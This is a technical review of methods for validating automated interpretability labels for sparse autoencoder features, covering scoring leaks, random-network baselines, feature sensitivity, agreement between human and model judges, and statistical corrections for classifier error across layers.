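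Van der Ben and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, several draws, an ICC of at least 0.5, and an overlap between the top features of at least twice chance. Passing would show that the score is repeatable, but not that it reflects the label, because a leaky test could also be perfectly repeatable.

### Comparing with something random

Even a repeatable score that depends on the explanation may not show whether the SAE found anything the model learned. Researchers test this by randomizing part of the system, and the result depends heavily on which part they randomize.

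Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features from each SAE. Fuzzing scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models, especially at larger model sizes. Scores were near chance in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

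A random network scrambles the word "papers" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still learn a feature for it. One feature from an untrained copy of Pythia-6.9B does respond to "papers", and the label "the word 'papers'" would be correct and deserve a high score. If this explains the control result, the scores are working properly but should not be treated as a measure of what the model has learned.

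Heap and colleagues found support for this in token entropy, which measures how many different tokens a feature responds to. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. In the random copies of Pythia-6.9B, features that responded to many tokens usually scored poorly. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still scored well, as one would expect of features that represent meanings.

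Random networks may also create some of the sparse structure that SAEs pick up. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks, and in some cases an SAE could describe the output more sparsely than the input. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move only while their cosine similarity with those values remained at least 0.8. In a third, the encoder directions stayed random, but the SAE could still learn the input threshold at which each feature fired.

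In the paper's headline comparison, the best of these restricted SAEs has an interpretability score of 0.87, and a fully trained one has 0.90. For each feature, GPT-4o mini used the feature's explanation to classify 100 snippets. The score is the share it classified correctly, averaged over 200 features from one training run. The table gives three other measures for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy with which a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering other facts.

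| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They say they are criticizing the measures, not rejecting SAEs. Their experiment on artificial data, where they knew the true features, supports this conclusion. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

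This result is less damaging to interpretability scores than it first appears. The version that came close to 0.90 had a nearly fixed decoder but an unconstrained encoder, and the encoder determines when a feature fires. Detection scores measure only how well a label predicts when the feature fires. An SAE with a good encoder should therefore score well even if its decoder directions are odd, and its labels may accurately describe what activates each feature.

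These interpretability scores distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones. When the encoder directions were random, interpretability fell sharply, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues' SAE with random weights scored close to chance.

A "nearly fixed" decoder also has more freedom to move than the term suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder could not line up fully with a concept's direction, as Korznikov and colleagues calculate, but it could still move much closer to one.

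Even so, the small gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is a serious reason for caution when using such scores to choose between SAE designs. A gain of 0.02 from a new design would be smaller than the difference between a normal decoder and one kept near its random starting point. The test also used random silent snippets, and harder ones might have separated the versions better.

### Whether the feature fires on similar text

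Detection checks that the label fits snippets on which the feature fires, but it hardly tests whether the feature fires on new text that fits the label. Suppose a feature labelled "'bank' in its financial sense" fires on only 60% of such uses. All ten firing snippets fit the label, and ten random snippets on which it doesn't fire almost certainly won't include any of the uses it misses, so the label scores 1.00. Someone who then uses the feature to find financial uses of "bank" will miss 40% of them.

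In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu (2025) measure how often a feature fires on new text that resembles its activating examples. They have a language model read those examples and write new texts with the same properties, then run the new texts through the model being studied and its SAE. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it fires. In detection, sensitivity has a different meaning: the share of firing snippets that the scorer accepts.

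The method doesn't need a written explanation of the feature, so a badly worded label can't lower the result. This is an advantage over tests like DAFI's, where an overly narrow label can get a perfect score because the test sentences come from the label.

A low result could mean that the feature is unreliable or that the new text wasn't similar enough to the original examples. Tian and colleagues therefore had people compare the original examples with the text that failed to activate the feature, and these people confirmed that the two were similar. Many features that looked interpretable from their examples had poor sensitivity.

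Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger in all seven SAE families studied, but Paulo and colleagues found that larger SAEs had slightly higher detection scores. Both can be true if larger SAEs split a concept among more features, each easy to describe but with gaps in what it covers. The feature for "sta" words that seemed to leave out "state" would be an example.

A sensitivity estimate needs a reasonable number of texts. If a feature fires on 7 of 10 texts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%. If it fires on 35 of 50, the interval runs from 56% to 81%.

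### Checks for categories based on statistics

When categories come from counting tokens, there is no explanation to shuffle and no scorer that could be misled by marks, so those two checks don't apply. The other checks apply with small changes.

Repeatability is the easiest property to check. A researcher can split the corpus in half, classify every feature on each half, and compute Cohen's kappa between the two sets of categories. Features near a threshold will often switch categories. If a feature fires 50 times and 80% of the firings are on one token, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the feature is about equally likely to fall on either side of an 80% cut-off. With 500 firings, the margin is 3.5 points. Repeating the classification on a second corpus shows which categories depend on the type of text.

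A random network is an even better baseline for category labels than for explanations, because token entropy partly separates trained networks from random ones. If an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights has as many "exact token" features as the real SAE, the count is not evidence of learning. It is more informative if the real SAE has many more features that fire over a whole topic. A second baseline fixes the SAE's encoder at random values to show how many features fall into each category by chance.

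For a feature in the "exact token" category, sensitivity is the share of the token's occurrences on which the feature fires. The decision procedure already uses this share. Measuring sensitivity for topic and concept features requires collecting or generating new text.

### What to report

A paper that relies on predictive scores should give:

- the corpus, the length of the snippets, and how the program chose firing and silent ones
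- the explainer and scorer, with their versions and prompts
- the best score from a rule that ignores the explanation, on the same items
- the score with shuffled explanations
- for fuzzing, how the program placed marks in silent snippets, and for simulation, the correlation within passages
- the number of independent draws, and the ICC or the overlap between the top features
- the score for at least one random baseline, with a note of which part was random
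- the feature's sensitivity, if anyone will use the feature to find or monitor text

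## How closely automated labels match human judgement

The first human scores for features came from Bricken and colleagues, who had an annotator score features by hand to measure how interpretable they were, not to test automated labels. Paulo and colleagues later compared their automated scores with human ratings. However, Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that the people in such earlier work did not do exactly the same task as the model, and that agreement was lower than in their own study.

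In later studies, people did different tasks, such as spotting an odd snippet, choosing a category or judging whether a feature changes the model's behaviour. People and machines agree closely on some of these tasks and poorly on others. A high agreement score can also come from comparing two people or two programs. The weight-based classifier's kappa of 0.83, for example, measures its agreement with a language model, so it is not evidence about human judgement.

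### Finding the odd snippet out

In intruder detection, a person or a model looks at five snippets and picks the one on which the feature does not fire. Nobody writes an explanation. Paulo and Belrose adapted the task from research on topic models, where people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. Each prompt takes four steps:

1. A program divides the feature's activations into ten bands of strength, picks one band at random, and draws four snippets of 32 tokens from it.
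2. It adds an intruder, a snippet that activates other features but not this one.
3. It marks the tokens that activate the feature. In the intruder, it marks random tokens, matching the average number in the other four, rounded down.
4. The rater picks the intruder.

A feature's score is the share of prompts on which the rater correctly picks the odd one out of five snippets, and guessing gives 20%. For the feature that fires on "bank" in financial text, four snippets would have "bank" marked and the fifth might be about football with "left" marked, so the rater could easily pick it out. If a feature had no coherent pattern, the rater would have to guess.

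The task therefore measures whether a feature is interpretable, not whether a particular label is right. It also tests little of where a feature's boundary lies, because the program draws the intruder from a general pool that will rarely contain near misses such as a river bank.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human raters for 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones.

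The correlation between the automated labels and the human scores is close to the best one could expect, because the human scores are noisy. Most of them come from 10 to 20 prompts. A feature with a true accuracy of 65% could score anywhere from 41% to 89% on 15 prompts, and noise of this size lowers any correlation.

To measure how well people agree with each other, two people rated a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five prompts per feature. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87, and Claude's correlations with the two people were 0.86 and 0.69. The two people probably judged the same prompts, because with so few per feature, chance differences between separate sets of prompts would probably have kept their correlation well below 0.87. If so, the 0.87 partly reflects both people finding the same prompts difficult. Forty features are too few to show that Claude agreed better with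 one person than the other.

Despite the high correlation, people mostly scored higher than Claude on the same feature. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that the model isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Memory may also have helped people, since they saw the same feature many times, while Claude saw every prompt in a fresh context. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the features to limit this advantage but could not remove it.

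The marks may also be a problem. Many features fire on several tokens in a snippet, sometimes adjacent ones. Four marks on a single phrase look different from four marks scattered at random, so a rater might find the intruder from the pattern of marks without understanding the feature. This is similar to the leak in fuzzing. It could raise the scores of both people and models, and perhaps the correlation between them.

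The next table compares the human intruder scores with several automated scores for the same 56 features.

| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder score |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Intruder detection, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| Intruder detection, QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Intruder detection, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
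| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

(These are Pearson correlations, which is why Claude's figure differs slightly from the rank correlation of 0.85.)

Detection and fuzzing scores depend on an explanation as well as on the feature, so they would be expected to follow human intruder scores less closely. Even so, detection's correlation of 0.50 is low for a measure that many papers use as a proxy for interpretability. Fuzzing has a higher correlation, 0.69, perhaps because it marks tokens, as intruder detection does. With only 56 features, though, the difference between the two correlations is uncertain.

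Example embedding scoring also works without a written explanation of the feature. A small model with 22 million parameters turns each snippet into a vector, and the score measures whether snippets that activate the feature are closer to one another than to snippets that don't. The method takes very little computing, but because each vector represents a whole snippet, it largely misses which token activated the feature.

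Paulo and Belrose also used intruders to test whether a feature means the same thing at different activation strengths. All five snippets activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different band of strength than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest snippets 51% of the time, but found a strong intruder among weak snippets only about 13% of the time, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. If every feature responded to one yes-or-no property, strength would carry no information and accuracy would stay near 20% throughout. No humans did this version of the test, so it is unclear whether people would see the same differences.

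### Predicting where a feature fires

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a new way of training SAEs, but it includes a human study to check the language model that scored them. Three annotators repeated both steps of the explain-and-test pipeline on 30 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they read snippets on which it fired, wrote an explanation of at most 30 words, and then chose which of 15 new snippets should activate it. GPT-5-mini did the same selection task using an explanation written by a language model.

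| Annotator | Answers that differed from GPT-5-mini's, out of 450 | Matching answers | Correlation of feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 15 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 11 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 12 | 97.3% | 0.74 |

The answers matched 97.3% of the time, but the scores had a correlation of only 0.74. Imbalance may explain the difference, since raw agreement makes the match look closer than it is when nearly every answer is "no".

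Kappa shows how much an imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers could matter. In the example test that Jin and colleagues print, for a feature about round shapes, six of the 15 snippets contain "round" or "circular". If 40% of answers are likewise "yes", agreement of 97.3% gives a kappa of 0.94. Kappa falls to 0.92 if only three in 15 answers are "yes", and to 0.78 if only one is. The answers therefore agree well at any plausible balance, and imbalance alone does not explain the lower correlation.

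A better explanation is that the features all had similar scores. The correlation compares each feature's score, meaning the share of its 15 snippets that the rater classified correctly. GPT-5-mini averaged about 0.92 in the main experiments, so most features probably had no more than two or three errors. Every answer on which a person and the model differ must be wrong for one of them, which moves their scores apart by 1/15, or 0.067. If human and model scores have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and $d$ is the difference between them for one feature, then

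$$r = 1 - \frac{\overline{d^2}}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the 12 differing answers each fall on a different one of the 30 features. The average of $d^2$ is then 0.4 × 0.067², or 0.0018. The correlation is 0.75 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, slightly less than one snippet, and 0.98 if the standard deviation is 0.20. Jin and colleagues don't publish the spread, but these examples show that the two figures are compatible.

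Imbalance may still contribute indirectly. A test with many easy silent snippets pushes every score towards 1, which shrinks the differences between features' scores.

The model's answers on individual snippets are therefore a good substitute for a person's. Its ranking of features is less reliable when nearly all of them score well, but the same is true when two models' rankings are compared. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the correlation between the two models' scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE design.

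The study also compared each annotator only with the model, not with the other annotators, so there is no human benchmark for the 0.74. It did not check whether the explanations agreed, either. Someone who wrote "circles" and someone who wrote "round or curved things" would give the same answers on most of these snippets.

### Assigning categories

Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 and 14% disagreement for the two students' check of GPT-4's five categories. They sometimes describe the 14% as disagreement between the two students and sometimes as disagreement between people and GPT-4. Disagreement between the students would measure how clear the categories are, while disagreement with GPT-4 would measure how accurate GPT-4 is.

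In the table for layer 24, GPT-4's labels match human ones on 78.6% of 500 features. Since both put a fifth of the features in each category, chance agreement is 20%, and kappa is (0.786 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.73. If two students with similar category shares disagreed on 14% of features, their kappa would be (0.86 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.83, which is close to the published 0.81. The 14% disagreement and the 0.81 kappa therefore most likely compare the students' labels with each other. GPT-4's labels differed from the human ones on about 21% of features.

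The kappas that Guo and colleagues report for each category appear to measure agreement between GPT-4 and people. Recomputing them from the table gives the published values for the semantic (0.78), syntactic (0.83), lexical (0.80) and prediction (0.74) categories. For "other", the recomputed value is 0.53, while the published value is 0.58.

Most of the mismatches involve this leftover category. GPT-4's label differed from the human label for 107 features, and for 76 of these one of the two labels was "other". The most common confusion was between "other" and "prediction", with 31 features, whereas "semantic" and "prediction" accounted for only 6. When GPT-4 and people both thought a feature had a pattern, they therefore usually agreed about what kind it was, and they differed more over whether there was a pattern to classify.

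Guo and colleagues say that the students validated GPT-4's labels, but also that they categorized features independently, so it is unclear whether the students could see the labels. If they could, their true agreement with GPT-4 may be lower than 78.6%.

When Claude 3 Opus relabelled 200 of the features with the same prompt, it agreed with GPT-4 more closely (kappa 0.84) than the human labels did (0.73). Guo and colleagues accept that such checks can't rule out biases that the models share. Two models reading the same 20 tokens may make the same mistake, so agreement between models should not replace a human-labelled sample.

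Labelling errors do not always change a study's conclusions. When Guo and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels, semantic features still predicted brain activity best, although their unique contribution fell from 0.048 to 0.035. Random changes are a mild test because the real mismatches are concentrated in one category.

The study by Mai and colleagues, in which two experts could see GPT-4o's suggestions, reports a kappa of 0.79. This also measures agreement between people, and the study does not report how often the final category matched GPT-4o's.

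If each expert had accepted GPT-4o's suggestions unchecked for a random half of the features, their 84.2% agreement could correspond to only 79% agreement when working alone, a kappa of about 0.72. The categories would still look usable, but neither figure measures GPT-4o's accuracy.

### Judging whether a feature changes behaviour

The clearest disagreement between people and a model comes from *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), which looked for features that control personality traits in the writing of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. A program first selected features that fired more often on one side of a contrast, such as descriptions of outgoing and reserved reactions to the same situation. Zhang and colleagues then amplified and suppressed each candidate feature while the model answered questions. The judges decided whether the answers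 stayed coherent and changed clearly in the expected direction.

It can be hard to decide whether a feature represents a personality trait. Adjusting one candidate for extraversion from one extreme to the other changed the model's answer from "kind and respectful" behaviour to being "full of energy and enthusiasm". A candidate for conscientiousness fired on 88% of conscientious reactions and 10% of the opposite ones, but the model's answer was still to stay "calm and focused" however the researchers adjusted the feature. Adjusting a candidate for openness changed an answer about attending art exhibitions into one about being immersed in beauty. Zhang and colleagues call that effect subtle but consistent, though a stricter judge might reject it.

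Three psychologists judged 723 candidates independently, then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large open-weight model, judged the same ones.

| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the model found 103 of the 138 features the psychologists kept, a recall of 75%. The psychologists kept only 103 of the 286 features the model chose, a precision of 36%.

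Raw agreement is (103 + 402) / 723, or 69.8%. Chance agreement and kappa are then:

$$P_e = \frac{286}{723}\cdot\frac{138}{723} + \frac{437}{723}\cdot\frac{585}{723} = 0.565$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.698 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} = 0.31$$

The psychologists agreed with each other fairly consistently even before their discussion. Their average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. The model did not reproduce their judgements. It was compared with their final consensus rather than their first opinions, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

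Agreement was limited partly because the model kept 40% of the candidates, while the psychologists kept only 19%. Even if the model's 286 choices had included all 138 of theirs, kappa would have been only 0.53. The model missed 35 of those 138, which lowered kappa further. Stricter selection would probably improve precision but reduce recall even more.

The model could still save time as a first filter. If psychologists reviewed only the features it kept, they would read 286 instead of 723, or 60% fewer, but miss a quarter of the valid ones. About 36% of what they read would be valid, compared with 19% in the full set. Zhang and colleagues divided the work similarly, with a psychologist auditing the model's labels and a panel of three settling the uncertain cases. The table doesn't support using the model's 286 features without a human check.

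### Rating explanations of input and output

In *From Input to Output*, a language model rates the agent's description of how a feature's input and output are related, and descriptions rated at least 4 out of 5 pass. To check these ratings, two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the descriptions of 40 features for plausibility on a five-point scale, without seeing the model's ratings or each other's.

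| Comparison | Same pass decision | Rank correlation of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 92.5% | 0.87 |
| Model and first researcher | 95.0% | 0.81 |
| Model and second researcher | 92.5% | 0.78 |

On pass decisions, the model agreed with each researcher about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers' kappa was 0.83, which implies that roughly two-thirds of their decisions had the same verdict, either pass or fail, so the high agreement did not come from a lopsided sample.

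The sample probably made the task easier than usual, though, because it deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, and clear failures are easy to recognise. Among all 250 features in the study, the average score after revision was 4.0, the pass mark, and many more cases were presumably borderline. When a second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rescored the eligible descriptions from that full set, it made the same pass decision on only 80.4%. The sample was also small, so the 95% interval around its 38 matching decisions out of 40 runs from 83% to 99%.

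The same two people agreed much less on the type of relation. The 70% agreement and kappa of 0.58 reported earlier for "equivalent", "shift" and "break" imply a chance agreement of 29%. If two people use three categories in the same proportions, chance agreement can't fall below 33%, so these two must have used the categories at different rates. For example, one may have counted looser associations as a "shift" where the other chose "break". A sharper definition might fix this kind of disagreement.

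The published agreement figures for relation labels measure only how often the two experts agreed with each other. No published figure measures how often people agreed with the classifier that produced the finding that 64% of features are "shifts", although the researchers reviewed its labels. Given how often the two experts differed, a different reviewer could change that percentage noticeably.

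### Explanations written by people

Parkhamchuk and Payne found that human explanations scored poorly on automated tests, which is unexpected if human judgement is the standard. Interpretability researchers wrote explanations for 27 features of Gemma-2-2B, using Neuronpedia, test sentences of their own and experiments that amplified the feature. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored these explanations alongside those from Delphi and from the agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built.

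| Test | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Text similarity | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne summarise the result as 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages over three tests. The experts trail by 14 to 16 points on the averages and by 23 to 27 points on detection. A human explanation had the highest score for only one of the 27 features.

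The experts may have written worse explanations, perhaps because they built theories on a few memorable snippets or tried to cover so many weak activations that they lost the main pattern. Alternatively, the explanations may have been good but the scorer could not apply them. Parkhamchuk and Payne favour this second view. They consider the human explanations better by their own criteria, which include covering edge cases and stating effects on the output, but they did not have independent people compare the explanations blind.

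Feature 1 is the best evidence for the second reading. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation was that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and it scored 59%. Delphi's score means that nearly all the firing snippets must have contained "so far", or something the scorer took for it, and almost none of the silent ones did. A careful reader using the human explanation would accept the same firing snippets and go wrong only on silent ones containing "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in ordinary text. The human explanation's low score therefore mostly reflects the scorer's trouble with a more complicated sentence.

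Feature 11 illustrates a different mismatch. The expert wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications, which describes the feature's effect on the output. Detection tests only how well an explanation predicts where the feature fires, so it can't measure whether a description of that effect is correct. The expert's explanation scored 55%, and Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this type.

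The human explanation for feature 7, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection. A useless label would score about 50%, so the scorer must have matched the explanation to snippets where the feature was inactive more often than to snippets where it was active. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the explanation held up when they tested it by hand. Either the scorer misread "nonstandard", or the explanation fits invented test sentences better than ordinary text.

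The results by type of feature also suggest that the scorer caused the experts' lower scores. For the five features that fire mostly on one token, the experts averaged 70.0% and the agent 91.6%. For the five whose firings are most spread out, the experts averaged 59.5% and Delphi 76.2%. With a full set of tools, the experts probably understood most of the features dominated by one token, but added exceptions and conditions that the scorer handled badly. The nearly equal scores for text similarity fit this account, because that test compares the explanation with the snippets without applying it as a rule. However, the test can confirm only that the experts had the right general subject.

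The comparison favours the automated explanations in two other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored them, and its own phrasing may be easier for it to use. The agent could also use its scores to revise its explanations, while the experts wrote to meet a list of quality criteria.

In the user study of semantic regexes, extra detail in an explanation misled people too. Longer explanations also aren't necessarily as good as human ones. Delphi generated 89 words listing weekday and time tokens for a feature that an expert described in 14. In the study by Jin and colleagues, people wrote short explanations and applied them themselves, and their answers matched the model's almost perfectly. This suggests that people can write explanations that work, at least when they aim for a simple rule and apply it themselves.

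The scorer's difficulty with qualified statements probably explains more of the gap than poor explanations do. A direct test would give both sets of explanations to people who wrote neither and see which set helps them predict more firings. Until someone runs that test, a low score for a careful human explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is wrong, and a high score for an automated one doesn't mean that an expert would prefer it.

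### Where human agreement limits the test

The table sets agreement between people beside agreement between people and machines. Some cells are empty because the study made no such comparison.

| Judgement | People with each other | People with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the intruder (Paulo and Belrose) | Correlation 0.87, 40 features | Correlation 0.84, 56 features |
| Predicting firing (Jin and colleagues) | | 97.3% of answers, correlation 0.74 |
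| Passing a relation as plausible (*From Input to Output*) | 92.5%, kappa 0.83 | 95.0% and 92.5% |
| Choosing one of five categories (Guo and colleagues) | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.73 |
| Choosing a category after seeing suggestions (Mai and colleagues) | Kappa 0.79 | |
| Naming the type of relation (*From Input to Output*) | Kappa 0.58 | |
| Judging an effect on behaviour (Zhang and colleagues) | Kappa 0.74 | Kappa 0.31 |

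Automated labels match human judgement most closely when the feature's activations determine the answer, such as which snippet is the intruder or which snippets activate the feature. Agreement is fairly good for clearly defined categories and weakest for effects on behaviour, where each judge has to decide how large a change counts. Agreement is higher for plausibility ratings, which also involve a threshold, but that sample included many easy cases.

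Low agreement between machine and human labels has different causes in different rows. The psychologists agreed with each other, so the model's kappa of 0.31 reflects a problem with the model or its prompt, and improving either could raise it. For the type of relation, the experts often disagreed with each other. If two people agree on 70% of features, a model can match both of them on those and at most one of them on the rest, so its average agreement with them can't exceed 85%.

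Several of these studies used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may close some of the gaps in the right-hand column, but they will not change the agreement between people in the middle column. Improving that requires clearer definitions, more informative snippets, or merging categories that people can't tell apart. Researchers should measure agreement between people first, because otherwise they won't know whether a disappointing result could be improved by a better model or a better codebook.

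## Whether labels hold across layers, models and training runs

People usually build and test a classifier on one layer of one model, then run it on other layers or models. A claim that the results hold elsewhere can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The classifier is as accurate at layer 20 as at layer 4 | Human labels for a random sample of layer 20's features |
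| Layer 20 has the same mix of categories as layer 4 | Each category's share at both layers, corrected for the classifier's errors there |
| The same features exist at both layers | A search for each feature's match, using its direction or the tokens on which it fires |

One claim can be true while the others are false. Two SAEs trained from different seeds could each have 30% single-token features without having any feature in common, and a classifier could be equally accurate on two layers with very different mixes of feature types.

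### Moving a classifier to another layer or model

The accuracy claim needs new human labels, though not as many as the original sample:

1. Run the classifier with its old thresholds and look for implausible results, such as the near-absence of single-token features in Llama Scope.
2. Draw about 200 features at random from the new layer, and have two people label them without seeing the classifier's answers.
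3. Compare the two people with each other, then with the classifier. For each category, compute the sensitivity and specificity (here, the shares of features inside and outside the category that the classifier gets right).
4. If the people agree with each other but the classifier does worse than before, choose new thresholds on half of the sample and test them on the other half. If the people disagree, revise the codebook first.
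5. Report the agreement and the thresholds for each layer separately.

Thresholds on a ratio, such as a top-token share of 80%, are more likely to carry over than thresholds on activation strength, whose scale changes between layers. New thresholds for each layer may match human judgement better, but a change in a category's share of features could then come from the thresholds. Computing these shares with both the old and the new thresholds shows how much the new thresholds change them.

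The closest evidence on skipping the new labels comes from language models that mark answers as right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured their quality with Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge has a $J$ of 1 and a judge no better than chance has a $J$ of 0. On the same set of biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 when it marked answers from one small model and 0.09 when it marked answers from another. In the harder of two subjects, applying the calibration from one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

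Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ for each model and sharing a calibration between models only if the difference in $J$ is small compared with its uncertainty. The same check makes sense for layers, but it needs many labels. With 200 labels per layer, the margin of error on a difference in $J$ is roughly 0.15, so a moderate loss of accuracy could go unnoticed.

### Correcting a category's share for classifier error

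Suppose a category's true share of a layer is $p$. A classifier with sensitivity $\alpha$ and specificity $\beta$ will put this share of features in the category:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = \alpha p + (1-\beta)(1-p)$$

The first term counts the features it correctly finds, and the second counts its false positives. Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula from epidemiology:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}$$

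Suppose a classifier puts 30% of features in the "concept" category at both layer 4 and layer 20, with a specificity of 0.90 at both. At layer 4 its sensitivity is 0.85, so the true share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 27%. At layer 20 the concepts are harder to recognise and its sensitivity is 0.60, so the true share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 40%. A paper that published only the observed shares would report no change between layers, even though the true share is about 50% larger at layer 20 than at layer 4.

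Labelling errors can also hide part of a change between layers when the error rates are the same at both. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows, for a similar problem in drug discovery, that the measured difference between two shares is then the real difference multiplied by $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, $J$ is 0.5, so a real increase from 20% to 40% is measured as an increase from 20% to 30%.

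When a category is rare, estimates of its prevalence depend most on the classifier's specificity, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes for content moderation. If 2% of features belong to a category, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 will assign 11.5% of features to it. Raising the sensitivity to 1 would increase that figure to 11.8%, but raising the specificity to 0.99 instead would reduce it to 2.7%.

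The correction can be very imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

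The formula also can't help when a classifier finds nothing, because there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations.

An alternative called PPI++, which Fiedler found more dependable, starts from the human labels. Let $h$ be the category's share among the human labels, and let $c_{\text{sample}}$ and $c_{\text{all}}$ be the classifier's shares in the same sample and in the whole layer. The estimate is

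$$h + \lambda\,(c_{\text{all}} - c_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If people put 38% of the sample in the category, the classifier puts 28% of the sample and 30% of the layer there, and $\lambda$ is 0.57, the estimate is 39%. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the "concept" example, in percentage points, with 200 randomly chosen features labelled at each layer.

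| Method | Layer 4 | Layer 20 | Difference between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.1 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.8 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| PPI++ | 4.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

At layer 20, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than a simple count of the human labels. Its main advantage is that it can reuse error rates measured on another layer, but reusing them is unsafe unless both layers have the same rates. If a random labelled sample is available from each layer, PPI++ is the better choice.

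### Category shares by depth

The common view is that early layers hold surface patterns, such as particular words, and later layers hold meanings. Several results fit this view. Guo and colleagues found that lexical features became much rarer with depth in GPT-2 XL. Semantic regexes also became more complex with depth. In the medical-records model of *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, 85.3% of features at layer 0 fired within a single clinical category, compared with 4.4% at layer 6. Results from the weight-based classifier are less clear because the pattern across layers differed between Gemma and Llama.

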